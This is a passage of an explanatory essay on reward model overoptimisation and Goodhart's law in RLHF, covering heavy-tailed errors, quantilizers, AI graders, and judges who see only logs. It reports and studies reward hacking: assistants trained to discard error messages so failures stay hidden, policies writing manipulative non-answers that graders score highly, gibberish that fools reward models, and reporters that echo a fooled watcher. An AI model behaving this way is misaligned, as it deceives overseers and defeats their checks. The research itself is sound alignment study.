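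If two people's heights add up to four metres, both are probably very tall, because human height has a light tail. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two people own a billion pounds between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, when V and E both have light tails, a very high verdict usually means that both are high. When only E has a heavy tail, a very high verdict usually means an enormous error on an ordinary answer.

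El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the options with the highest J and calculate how V changes as they keep fewer. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed number, which produces a heavy tail. The results below are for independent V and E.

| True success, V | Error, E | Effect of ever stronger selection on V |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
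| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its average before selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and J becomes an almost perfect guide |

The second row has a level stretch because the expected amount by which an exponential error exceeds a threshold, given that it does, is the same for every threshold. Once the bar is so high that every option needs a sizeable error to clear it, good and bad options clear it by the same margin on average, and J no longer distinguishes between them. The level can be quite high, such as 0.90 when the standard deviation of the error is a tenth of the range of V.

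When errors follow a power law, an option that needs a larger error to reach the cutoff tends to exceed it by more. Options with a low V need larger errors, so among the top options a higher verdict is a sign of lower success.

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can do harm, where ρ is the overall correlation between J and V. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of the options. With 0.99, it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is too pessimistic as a general rule. In one of their own examples, where V also followed a power law, it put the limit at about one option in 256, but the correlation among the top options turned negative only when the share selected was about one in four million.

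Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for when the bar for selection keeps rising. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V of the selected options approaches the average without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected options rises without limit.

They also show that a KL penalty gives little protection against heavy tails. Suppose that one answer in a billion scores 1,000 or more. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If one answer in 10^15 scores 100,000 or more, giving those answers 0.01% of the time produces the same gain at a KL divergence of about 0.002. With ever more extreme scores, a policy can reach any average reward while its KL divergence stays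 close to zero, and its true success may be no better than before. This doesn't work with an exponential tail, because extreme answers are so rare that the divergence is about 10 in both cases.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and V might then grow too.

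A mark out of ten and a probability of approval can't have heavy tails, because both have a maximum. A reward model's score usually has no maximum, so Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. The larger model's scores on text written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search found no sign of a heavy tail, but it covered only a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

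Selection can fail even when the tails are light. In the example of the judge who is right 82% of the time, J never exceeds 1, yet strong optimisation left only 2.5% of the answers correct. The results showing that V rises all assume that the error is independent of V. In this example the error depended on V, since the judge's largest error in an answer's favour, 0.98, occurred only on wrong answers.

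### When errors depend on success

One reader made this objection to Kwa in the comments on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, where Kwa had described an earlier version of the theorems. The reader argued that E is only a name for the difference between J and V, although writing J = V + E suggests that every verdict contains the true success plus some noise. If we call one of any two unrelated functions the verdict and the other the truth, the difference between them can't be independent of the truth, because it is calculated from the truth. Where the verdict is highest, the difference is likely to be large and the truth nothing special. On this view, a verdict may agree with success on familiar answers more or less by coincidence, and disagree on others.

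Kwa agreed that independence is an "extremely strong assumption" and probably the biggest weakness of the work, but defended the sum as a natural description. The verdict may omit some things that matter, and things that don't matter, such as tricks that fool the overseer, may raise it. Each of these can be added or subtracted as a term. Kwa also argued that if a developer had trained the reward to approximate V, their agreement would come from real features of the data rather than coincidence. Kwa hoped to prove a result under the weaker assumption that the errors average zero at every level of success.

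The 2024 paper shows that this isn't enough. Suppose that V is normal with variance 1. The judge is perfect on answers whose true success is above 1 or below −1. On the middling answers in between, the verdicts have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, which average zero. Answers that truly deserve a 6 are extremely rare, and a verdict of 6 is roughly 300,000 times more likely to come from a middling answer that the judge has overrated. However high the bar, the average success of the selected answers never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the better middling answers need less luck to clear the bar.)

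Some indirect evidence also suggests that errors depend on success in practice. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in reward models. If the errors were also independent of success, more optimisation should keep helping. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation, though they allow that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the ones they examined.

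Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence altogether. They first let V and E be normal with covariance c. If V has variance 1, the average success of options with a verdict above a high bar m is approximately

m × (1 + c) / (1 + s² + 2c).

With c = 0, this is the interview formula again. As long as V varies more than E, success keeps rising with the bar even if the two are dependent. This result comes from assuming a normal distribution. When two variables are jointly normal, the average of one is a straight-line function of the other, so a verdict that is a good sign among ordinary answers is a good sign at every level. No jointly normal model can reproduce the invented example, where the judge's verdict stops being a good sign at some levels.

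Their second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when success is lower. Success can't go below zero, and selection drives it all the way there. In this example, heavier tails make the decline slower. Doubling the bar divides average success by four if the frequency of errors falls with the cube of their size, and by 16 if it falls with the fifth power, which is a lighter tail. The decline is faster with the lighter tail because a very large error is then a surer sign that success is close to zero.

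If success has no lower limit, the result can be worse still. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of success, but the error distribution has a heavier tail for worse options. Selecting on the verdict then makes average success fall without limit. A developer who checked only the average and typical size of the judge's errors at each level of quality would not detect the problem.

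These cases are artificial, and nobody has shown that human judges make errors of exactly these kinds. But a judge who can be fooled only by bad answers is plausible, and light tails offer no assurance for such a judge.

### What the judge leaves out

Errors can also come to depend on success because the judge pays attention to only some of what matters. The model of limited resources that Neth discusses comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which illustrates it with a website that recommends content. The website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of all four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely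 hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which start at 3 each, and the true value is the sum of those two plus diversity and well-being, which start at 6.4 each. The true value starts at 18.8. If the system shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, all four soon reach 5, where the true value peaks at 20. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The true value is then 14.1.

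The error, J − V, equals minus the features that the designers left out, so pushing those features down makes the error grow, even with no noise or illusion. A judge who marks an AI system's programs for what they do, and never thinks about their security, is in the same position if making a program secure takes effort that could go into more functionality.

How bad the outcome is depends on how far the omitted features can fall, and in this example they stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Roughly, the conditions are that no feature can become extremely high or low while the overall value stays good. This result applies to a fixed proxy, and they also show that a person can do better by changing the proxy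 as the situation changes.

### Quantilizers

All these failures get worse when selection is strong, or appear only then, so a natural response is to limit its strength. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called a quantilizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the kind of failure Taylor had in mind, in which a system tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

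A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take, and how often they take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. If q = 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. So if ordinary behaviour causes an expected harm of c that the proxy doesn't capture, a quantilizer causes at most c/q, or ten times as much when q = 0.1. This bound holds even if the person using it doesn't know which actions are harmful. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Taylor's proof that quantilizing also gets the highest proxy score of any method with the same cap on likelihood, because it puts as much probability as the cap allows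 on the best-scoring actions.

In the example of the 82% judge, the ordinary actions are the model's starting answers, and the convincing errors rank first.

| q | Correct | Wrong but convincing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 80% |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer does slightly better than the best result from training with a KL penalty. At q = 0.01, 80% of its picks are convincing errors. The guarantee still holds, because 80% is exactly 100 times their starting share of 0.8%, and 100 times is the limit at this q. Choosing q well therefore requires a rough idea of how common the harmful actions are. The results on tails also apply here, because picking from the top fraction q is the same as setting a threshold for the verdict.

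The guarantee depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. If people take a disastrous action once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it once in 10,000 times. The guarantee also depends on the effects that the proxy misses being only harmful. If ordinary behaviour has large unmeasured benefits as well as large unmeasured harms, the two can cancel out in the average, and a low average harm then doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer will do little harm.

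The cap also limits performance, because it applies to excellent actions as well as harmful ones. If one starting answer in 10,000 is brilliant, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will give a brilliant answer at most once in 1,000 times, even if the judge recognises every one. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as trading capability for safety, with q as the setting that a user can adjust. Worley doubts that the trade is worth much, because it isn't clear how a system with too little optimisation would do better than choosing at random. This is too harsh for the example above, where choosing from the top half raised the correct share from 60% to 98%. The objection is stronger for tasks in which good results are very rare.

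The trade-off is harder for plans with many steps. If a system quantilizes each of 20 steps with q = 0.5, a harmful sequence can become up to 2^20 (about a million) times as likely as before. To keep the cap at 2, the system has to rank and sample whole plans, which requires a good estimate of how often people carry out each one.

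## The reward model as a second proxy

Researchers have studied the reward model's error about the judge, M − J, more than any other part of the problem.

### How the network learns the judge's choices

Christiano and colleagues converted scores into choice probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, P(A over B) = e^M(A) / (e^M(A) + e^M(B)), which is still standard. To fit the network, the developer adjusts it to minimize the sum of −ln P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the network gave to the answer the judge chose. A comparison adds 0.31 to the total if the chosen answer is a point ahead and 1.31 if it is a point behind, so the choices the network predicts worst have the most influence. If 80 out of 100 judges prefer A to B, the total is lowest when A leads by ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points.

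The reward model is fitted only to answers that somebody compared. It can score any other text too, but that score depends on how the model generalises. The first comparisons are between answers from the untrained policy, which are mostly mediocre. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that the reward model can therefore be unreliable about very good answers. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, and so away from the answers the reward model was fitted to.

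Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, show how much can depend on this generalisation. They fitted 25 reward models to the same human comparisons of summaries, changing only the random settings. The largest models all predicted people's choices in new comparisons about 71% of the time. But when two models with separate pretraining (the first stage of learning, from general text) each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably over near-ties, but each model scored its own picks much higher than the others did, and the disagreements grew as a policy trained.

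### Measuring the gap with a stand-in judge

The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices, then optimised against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

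The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score. The fitted curves are

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score improves early on, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to its starting value.

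Best-of-n sampling moves away from the original policy slowly as n grows, because its KL divergence is only ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to pick from and is still 1.16 with 60,000.

The researchers found these curves by trying different forms, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But the best-of-n curve, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

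Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher peak gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

In this experiment the gold model stands in for J. A falling gold score means that M is diverging from J, but it does not measure J − V, because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If the gold model scored confident mistakes highly, a policy that learned to make them would count as improving. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention the robot hand as an example of what it leaves out. The gold model is also easier to imitate than a person, because it is always consistent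 and has the same kind of architecture as the models that imitate it.

Human comparisons provide some evidence too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this understates the problem, because the two models shared their pretraining data. Both models also learned from the same pool of judges, so the check couldn't reveal mistakes the judges shared.

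Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a system does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can also get high scores on new questions, but those scores no longer indicate good answers.

### Why success can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction.

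A walk across a field works the same way. Suppose the proxy is the distance travelled north, while true success is the distance travelled in a direction 60° east of north. Each metre a walker goes north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to true success. The walker then reaches a fence running 60° west of north. Each metre along the fence still adds 0.5 to the proxy, but it takes 0.5 off true success because the fence points 120° away from the true direction.

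Progress north slows at the fence, and the developer can use this slowdown to decide when to stop. Suppose we know only that the angle between the proxy and the true direction is at most θ. A path at an angle ψ to the proxy increases the proxy by cos ψ per metre. In the worst case, the true direction lies on the other side of the proxy, at an angle of ψ + θ to the path. Following the path then reduces true success if this angle exceeds 90°, which happens when cos ψ < sin θ. The developer should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. In the field, sin 60° is 0.87, but following the fence gains only 0.5 metres north per metre walked, so the walker should stop there.

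If the true direction had been 60° west of north, the fence would have run straight along it. A walker who follows the rule gives up this possible gain because they don't know which side the true direction is on.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. Without it, true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the world. It may suit cases where a fall would be very harmful.

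The rule also needs a trustworthy limit on θ. The researchers suggest that expert judgement could help estimate it. But if the experts make the same mistakes as the judge, their estimate limits the angle between M and J, and V may lie further away. The guarantee then fails, and in the worst case the policy does as badly as it would have without the rule.

### High scores for gibberish

M makes some errors that no judge would make. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that gets high scores. Their main target was an openly available reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. They trained a language model using only the target's scores, then compared its outputs with GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

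In the more successful of two versions, all 800 outputs scored higher than the GPT-5 answers, averaging 43.8 against 17.5. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The reward model gave GPT-5's story 30.6, and gave 43.8 to a jumble of repeated programming terms and scraps of different languages. Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so the search had found particular kinds of nonsense that the reward model overrates.

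A developer would catch this by reading a single output. The researchers also designed the search to leave ordinary language and used no KL penalty, so normal training might never produce such text. But the target's top ranking did not reveal the problem, presumably because the test contains ordinary answers.

### Penalties and ensembles

A KL penalty discourages this kind of gibberish, because a language model rarely writes it to begin with. For subtler errors, the penalty mostly limits how far training goes. Gao and colleagues found that, with or without a penalty, the gold score depended only on the distance from the starting policy, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. In the example of the 82% judge, a moderate penalty also helped only by stopping training before the convincing errors became dominant.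 Eisenstein and colleagues add that a KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and limits good changes as well as bad ones.

Another repair is to score each answer with an ensemble of reward models, and either average the scores or lower the answer's score when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported encouraging results with a gold model in place of people. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and were less optimistic. They had reward models pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with the starting policy's summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't.

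The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a question doesn't change the result. The median of five models' scores could therefore be meaningless, so the researchers changed the fitting to pull the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

The ensembles didn't help when all their members made the same mistake, because averaging reward models, like averaging judges, reduces only the errors they don't share. In the comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained on the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. In a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length, although the ones people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

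### Fresh labels

The developer can also keep going back to the judges for new verdicts, as in the 2017 experiments. In iterated RLHF, the developer does this in rounds and refits the reward model each time. Judges would reject the gibberish as soon as they saw it, and the new reward model would learn to score it low.

The reinforcement learning curve gives a rough idea of the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, then each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total is

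R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than with a single round. Going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Gao and colleagues assume here that α and β are the same in every round, and they expect the formula to break down when rounds get very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a gold model instead of people. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the better methods kept it positive at that distance, but most methods gained little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. The best approach was to keep all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restart the policy from its original state each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised state often failed to recover.

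When people give the labels, this process makes M a better copy of J. An invented example shows why that may not be enough.

| Answer | V | J | M before fresh labels | M after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

At first, training favours gibberish. The fresh labels fix this and make M match J exactly, but the convincing mistake now gets the highest score. Before the fresh labels, the reward model happened to give that answer a 6, which was closer to the true value of 2 than the judge's 8. The correction raised the reward model's score to 8 as well. A developer who measured only M − J would see the error disappear.

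Fresh labels can also reduce J − V if they lead to better judging. People who see the same trick in hundreds of answers may start to recognise it, or the developer may notice it and change the instructions for judging.

### AI graders

Because human verdicts are slow and expensive, developers now often use an AI grader, a language model that marks outputs in a person's place. It can mark every output during training, so fresh labels are always available. But its verdict, G, is only a proxy for what a person would say. If a reward model learns from an AI grader, the total error has three parts:

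M − V = (M − G) + (G − J) + (J − V).

Using the AI grader's marks directly as the reward removes the first part and leaves the other two.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the 2022 design with AI graders. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold grader and marked answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fitted smaller graders to its marks, then trained policies against the smaller graders. When the smaller graders gave marks without reasoning first, the marks they gave rose while the gold marks fell, as in 2022. When the smaller graders had learned from the gold grader's reasoning and wrote out their own before marking, the policies earned very high gold marks, even on new questions. The two types of grader had matched the gold marks about equally well on a fixed set of answers, so that test didn't predict what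 would happen in training.

The high marks were misleading. The policies had learned to write responses that didn't do what the user asked but that the gold grader still scored highly, even though the researchers had added a rule to the grading instructions to prevent manipulative answers. One small policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing test marked by another AI grader, GPT-4.1. Here M − G was small, and the policy still failed. Someone who asked for a story would presumably notice that they hadn't got one, so most of the error was probably in G − J.

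Using several AI graders has much the same limits as using several reward models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI grader's mark as the true reward plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. More graders won't stop this if they share the bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school maths problems with known answers, using the combined marks of several AI graders as the reward. The rewards were smoother than with a single grader, but they kept rising after the policy's accuracy had started to fall.

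A weak grader may reward bad answers even when it has the correct one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a small AI grader that was given the correct solution to each maths problem. Its marks kept rising after the policy's accuracy had peaked, while the policy filled its answers with stray brackets and formatting codes. A KL penalty limited this. Gradient regularisation, which steers training away from policies where a small change would alter the reward sharply, also limited it and gave better final results.

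Developers can also retrain the grader on the policy's latest outputs, as the WebRL system does for AI agents that use websites. But *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers through the screen, describes keeping graders reliable under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

AI graders can also replace people in the tests meant to catch these errors. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an AI grader that rated software from 1 to 5. A second AI system rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the marking criteria. The grader stopped giving usable ratings, so the testing program filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the grader's own ratings had been, and the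 system kept the change.

This is one engineer's account of a small test. Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 software directories, and the other 39 reference ratings came from a model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers' ratings to within 0.3 points on average. A grader could therefore improve its results by copying that model's mistakes.

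## When the judge cannot see what happened

Fresh labels bring M closer to J, but they don't help a judge who sees only part of what the system did, like the people who watched the robot hand from one side. AI systems now carry out long tasks in the background, and a person who clicks thumbs-up on the result has rarely looked at every web page the system opened or every command it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards in this situation.

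### A judge who fills in the gaps

Call everything that happens during a task an episode. The judge sees only a record of it, such as a log file, and different episodes can leave the same record. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the judge considers which episodes might have left this record, gives each a probability, and rates the record by their average success:

J(record) = sum over episodes of (probability the judge gives the episode) × (V of the episode).

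The researchers assume that the judge has no other weakness. The judge knows how good each episode would be and chooses between records according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers consider this optimistic because real judges make other mistakes too. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns J up to a constant that makes no difference, so M − J is zero and any harm comes from J − V.

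In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5. The assistant can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If the CUDA installation then fails, CUDA doesn't appear in the log. We assume that a hidden failure loses 1 point more than a visible one, because the judge dislikes having failures hidden.

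If a log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A judge who thinks these are equally likely rates the log at −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True success, V | Verdict, J |
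|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards any error | (11 − 5)/2 = 3 | (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 |

Training on the judge's scores teaches the assistant to discard error messages, even though the judge dislikes this and partly suspects it. The judge scores a visible failure −4 and a log with no errors −2, because the judge allows for the chance that nothing went wrong.

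A more suspicious judge would help here. If the judge assigns probability h to a hidden failure, the silent log scores 1 − 6h, which drops below −4 once h is above 5/6. The judge therefore has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before logging errors scores better than staying silent. Lang and colleagues trained policies with simulated judges, varying the suspicion and the penalty for hiding, and the behaviour switched where the formula predicted.

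A judge who knew the assistant's habits could also read the log correctly. Once the assistant always tries CUDA and discards errors, a silent log always means a hidden failure. A judge who knew this would rate it −5, and the average verdict would equal the true value of 3. But training changes those habits. A judge who says 50% may have been right about an earlier version, which often did stop after the drivers. The judge's reading of the log relies on a statistical regularity of the kind Goodhart described, and training puts pressure on it.

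### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues split the judge's error in two. The overestimation error of an episode is the amount by which J exceeds V, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which V exceeds J, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy does,

J = V + overestimation − underestimation.

For the assistant that discards errors, this is 3 + 1.5 − 0 = 4.5. The researchers define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy.

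- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average verdict and a higher overestimation error.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower true success and a lower underestimation error.

Their theorem assumes that a given episode always leaves the same record. If one policy is truly best but doesn't get the highest verdict, and another gets the highest verdict but isn't truly best, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the first. The second policy has a higher verdict J and a lower true value V, so its J − V is higher. Since J − V is overestimation minus underestimation, the second policy must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation.

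Discarding errors is deceptive inflation. For an example of overjustification, suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after installing the drivers is best, with a true success of 1, but the judge rates it at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error has a true value of −2.5, and the judge rates it correctly, so training selects it. The assistant makes an attempt that scores 3.5 points lower than stopping, because a visible failure proves that it isn't hiding one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

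In this second case, no amount of suspicion from the judge leads to the right choice. Stopping always leaves a silent log. Trying CUDA and discarding errors leaves the same log when it fails and a visible success when it works. It therefore gets a higher average verdict than stopping whatever its chance of success, even though stopping is the best choice when that chance is below one in three.

The researchers borrow a definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An assistant can do this without any aim involving the judge, so "deceptive" doesn't imply intent here. The theorem is close to an accounting identity, and it doesn't predict how large the loss will be. But it gives developers a reason to look for two different symptoms, because an assistant whose good work is all visible to the judge may be wasting time on making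 it visible.

### When the developer knows what the judge believes

A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could try to correct for them, by looking for values of V that would lead a judge with those beliefs to give the recorded verdicts. This sometimes works. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and then NumPy, an add-on worth another 5. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the assistant stopped or that it succeeded quietly. Other logs are unambiguous, and they let the developer work out that Python alone is worth 1. Suppose the judge gives the ambiguous log 5.5 and is 90% sure that NumPy is there. The developer can solve

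0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

and find that a quiet success is worth x = 6, which is correct.

The same method fails for CUDA. When the installation succeeds, there are no errors to discard, so the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have discarded them. Both kinds of success are worth 11, but the verdicts depend only on the average of their values, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each kind is. If the judge thinks them equally likely, values of 31 for a success where errors would have been discarded and −9 for one where they would have been logged also average 11. These values would lead to the same verdict in every comparison, so more comparisons can't rule them out. An assistant trained on them would always discard errors.

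In general, the judge's probabilities form a table B, with a row for each record and a column for each episode. The verdicts depend on the episode values V only through the product BV, so adding any N with BN = 0 to V leaves the verdicts unchanged. Lang and colleagues assume that an episode's value is a sum of rewards for the states it passes through, so N must be such a sum too. This rules out every nonzero N in the NumPy example, but not in the CUDA example. They call the set of remaining N the ambiguity.

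They tested the correction in four versions of the two examples, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method produced the right one in three. It failed in the version from the table above, where the assistant kept discarding errors. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

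Real beliefs are much harder to write down. A log may have thousands of lines, and no judge has a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced it. The researchers prove, however, that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about V.

### Asking the system what happened

The assistant has information that the judge lacks, so the judge might ask it whether it discarded any errors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions truthfully.

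"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video is rated highest. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still lead to a perfect video. To predict that video, the predictor must in some way represent the fake or the tampering in its internal calculations. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to get this information out.

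The obvious method is to add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer trains the reporter on cases where people know the answer and hopes it will also answer correctly in harder cases. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well in training.

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms.
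- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose people label 1,000 answers and get 10 of them wrong because the video fooled them. Both reporters match the 990 correct labels. The human simulator also matches the 10 wrong ones, so the direct translator scores lower because it answers those correctly. If the developer finds and removes the 10, the two reporters tie, and the data still doesn't favour the translator. The system may later find a plan that fools everyone, and the human simulator will then report that the diamond is safe.

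Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that training would still produce a direct translator, since the predictor already computes what is happening and translating the result may be the most natural way to use it. But they want a method that would succeed even in the worst case, because one that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones with little warning. They therefore reject any method if they can describe one coherent way it could fail, so their arguments show only that failure is possible.

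One proposed method is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. The labels are now right in some cases where the watchers are wrong, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary watcher would no longer fit all the labels. But the reporter could still fit them by simulating an extremely thorough watcher, who checks for every trick that a person could think of. This reporter would fail when the system used a trick based on physics that no human understands.

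AI assistants could teach the operator that physics. The three researchers find a problem even if the assistants are honest and as helpful as they can be. Explaining everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor did. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. A developer on a fixed budget would end up with an operator who understands more than before, but still less than the predictor represents.

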